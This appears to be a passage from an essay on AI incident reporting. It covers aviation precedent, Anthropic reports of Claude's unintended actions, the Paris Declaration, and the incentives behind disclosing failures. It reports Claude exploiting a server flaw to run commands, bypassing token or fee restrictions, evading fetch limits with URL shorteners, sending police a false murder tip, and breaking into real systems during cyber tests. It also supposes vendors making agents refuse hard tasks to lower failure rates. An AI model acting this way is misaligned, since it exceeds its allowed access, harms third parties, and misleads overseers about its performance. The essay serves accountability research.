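Aviation is the usual model for sharing incident reports. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, separate from the regulator that punishes violations. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe errors and near misses, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons. But this information mainly helps people who fly, maintain and design aircraft, not passengers deciding whether to board. The system is therefore a better precedent for finding faults than for changing how much people rely on a product.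 Voluntary reports also can't show how often something goes wrong, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

No field study appears to have measured whether incident reports change how people use AI agents. The clearest changes so far have been among testers. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

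Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides the unintended actions into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it makes the report harder for outsiders to check.

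In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

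The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in the week of its October 9 report, and how they called the delay unacceptable. About 80 days passed before the police were told, and for 72 of them Anthropic had not noticed the tip. A rule requiring companies to report incidents soon after discovering them would have saved little time here.

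Companies can also miss incidents they are looking for. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, so the outside review helped before the reviewers had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

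### The Paris Call

In November 2026 several governments and AI companies promised to share more of this information. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits them to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The signatories also call for rapid alert systems and see value in classifying incidents consistently and sharing timely information about serious ones.

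The Dutch government's copy lists nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and notes that the statement remains open to new endorsements.

The promises are loosely worded. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the text sets no deadline for reporting an incident. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks effective enforcement. The text describes companies and governments sharing incident reports but doesn't mention sharing them with users. A developer choosing an agent would probably get more useful information from the public repository, if its tests resemble the developer's work.

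### Reluctance, gaming and unfair rejection

In theory, most companies should publish their failure rates voluntarily. The company with the best record gains by publishing it. Customers then think less of the companies that stay silent, which gives the next best company a reason to publish too. This continues until only the company with the worst record stays silent. Erlei and colleagues point out that in practice sellers often publish flattering figures and delay bad news or hide it among details. Before the law required food labels, makers of healthier products tended to disclose voluntarily, while others often didn't.

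Vendors have an incentive to game figures they are required to publish. Public report cards encouraged hospitals to select lower-risk patients. A vendor could similarly make its agent refuse difficult tasks, which would lower the failure rate without making the agent better at them. Published figures should therefore include the tasks an agent refused or handed back.

Results also go out of date. If a vendor replaces the model after 1,000 of the 1,500 tasks, only the last 500 describe the current version. Even if all 500 succeeded, they would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, three times the limit in the supervision example. Each result should include the model version and the date. Pooling results also helps, because 50 teams together could repeat the whole trial within days of an update.

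The hardest problem may be that reports of failure drive people away from a useful agent. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned away from a useful algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and a widely shared report could drive away thousands of people at once. Without users, the agent would produce no new results.

Publishing every result might not prevent this. Suppose one agent is known to save an hour on each task, while another would either save two hours or waste two. If the early signs for the second agent are poor, everyone will sensibly choose the first and never find out whether the second was better. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model with this outcome, and cite another in which more accurate reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely.

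One remedy is to keep testing the rejected agent on a few supervised tasks. If each of the 50 teams gave it one task a week, they would have 1,500 results after 30 weeks, but the vendor might have replaced the model by then. A smaller trial could still show that an early report had greatly exaggerated the problem. After six weeks, 300 tasks without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 1%, if the teams checked the work closely enough to notice failures.
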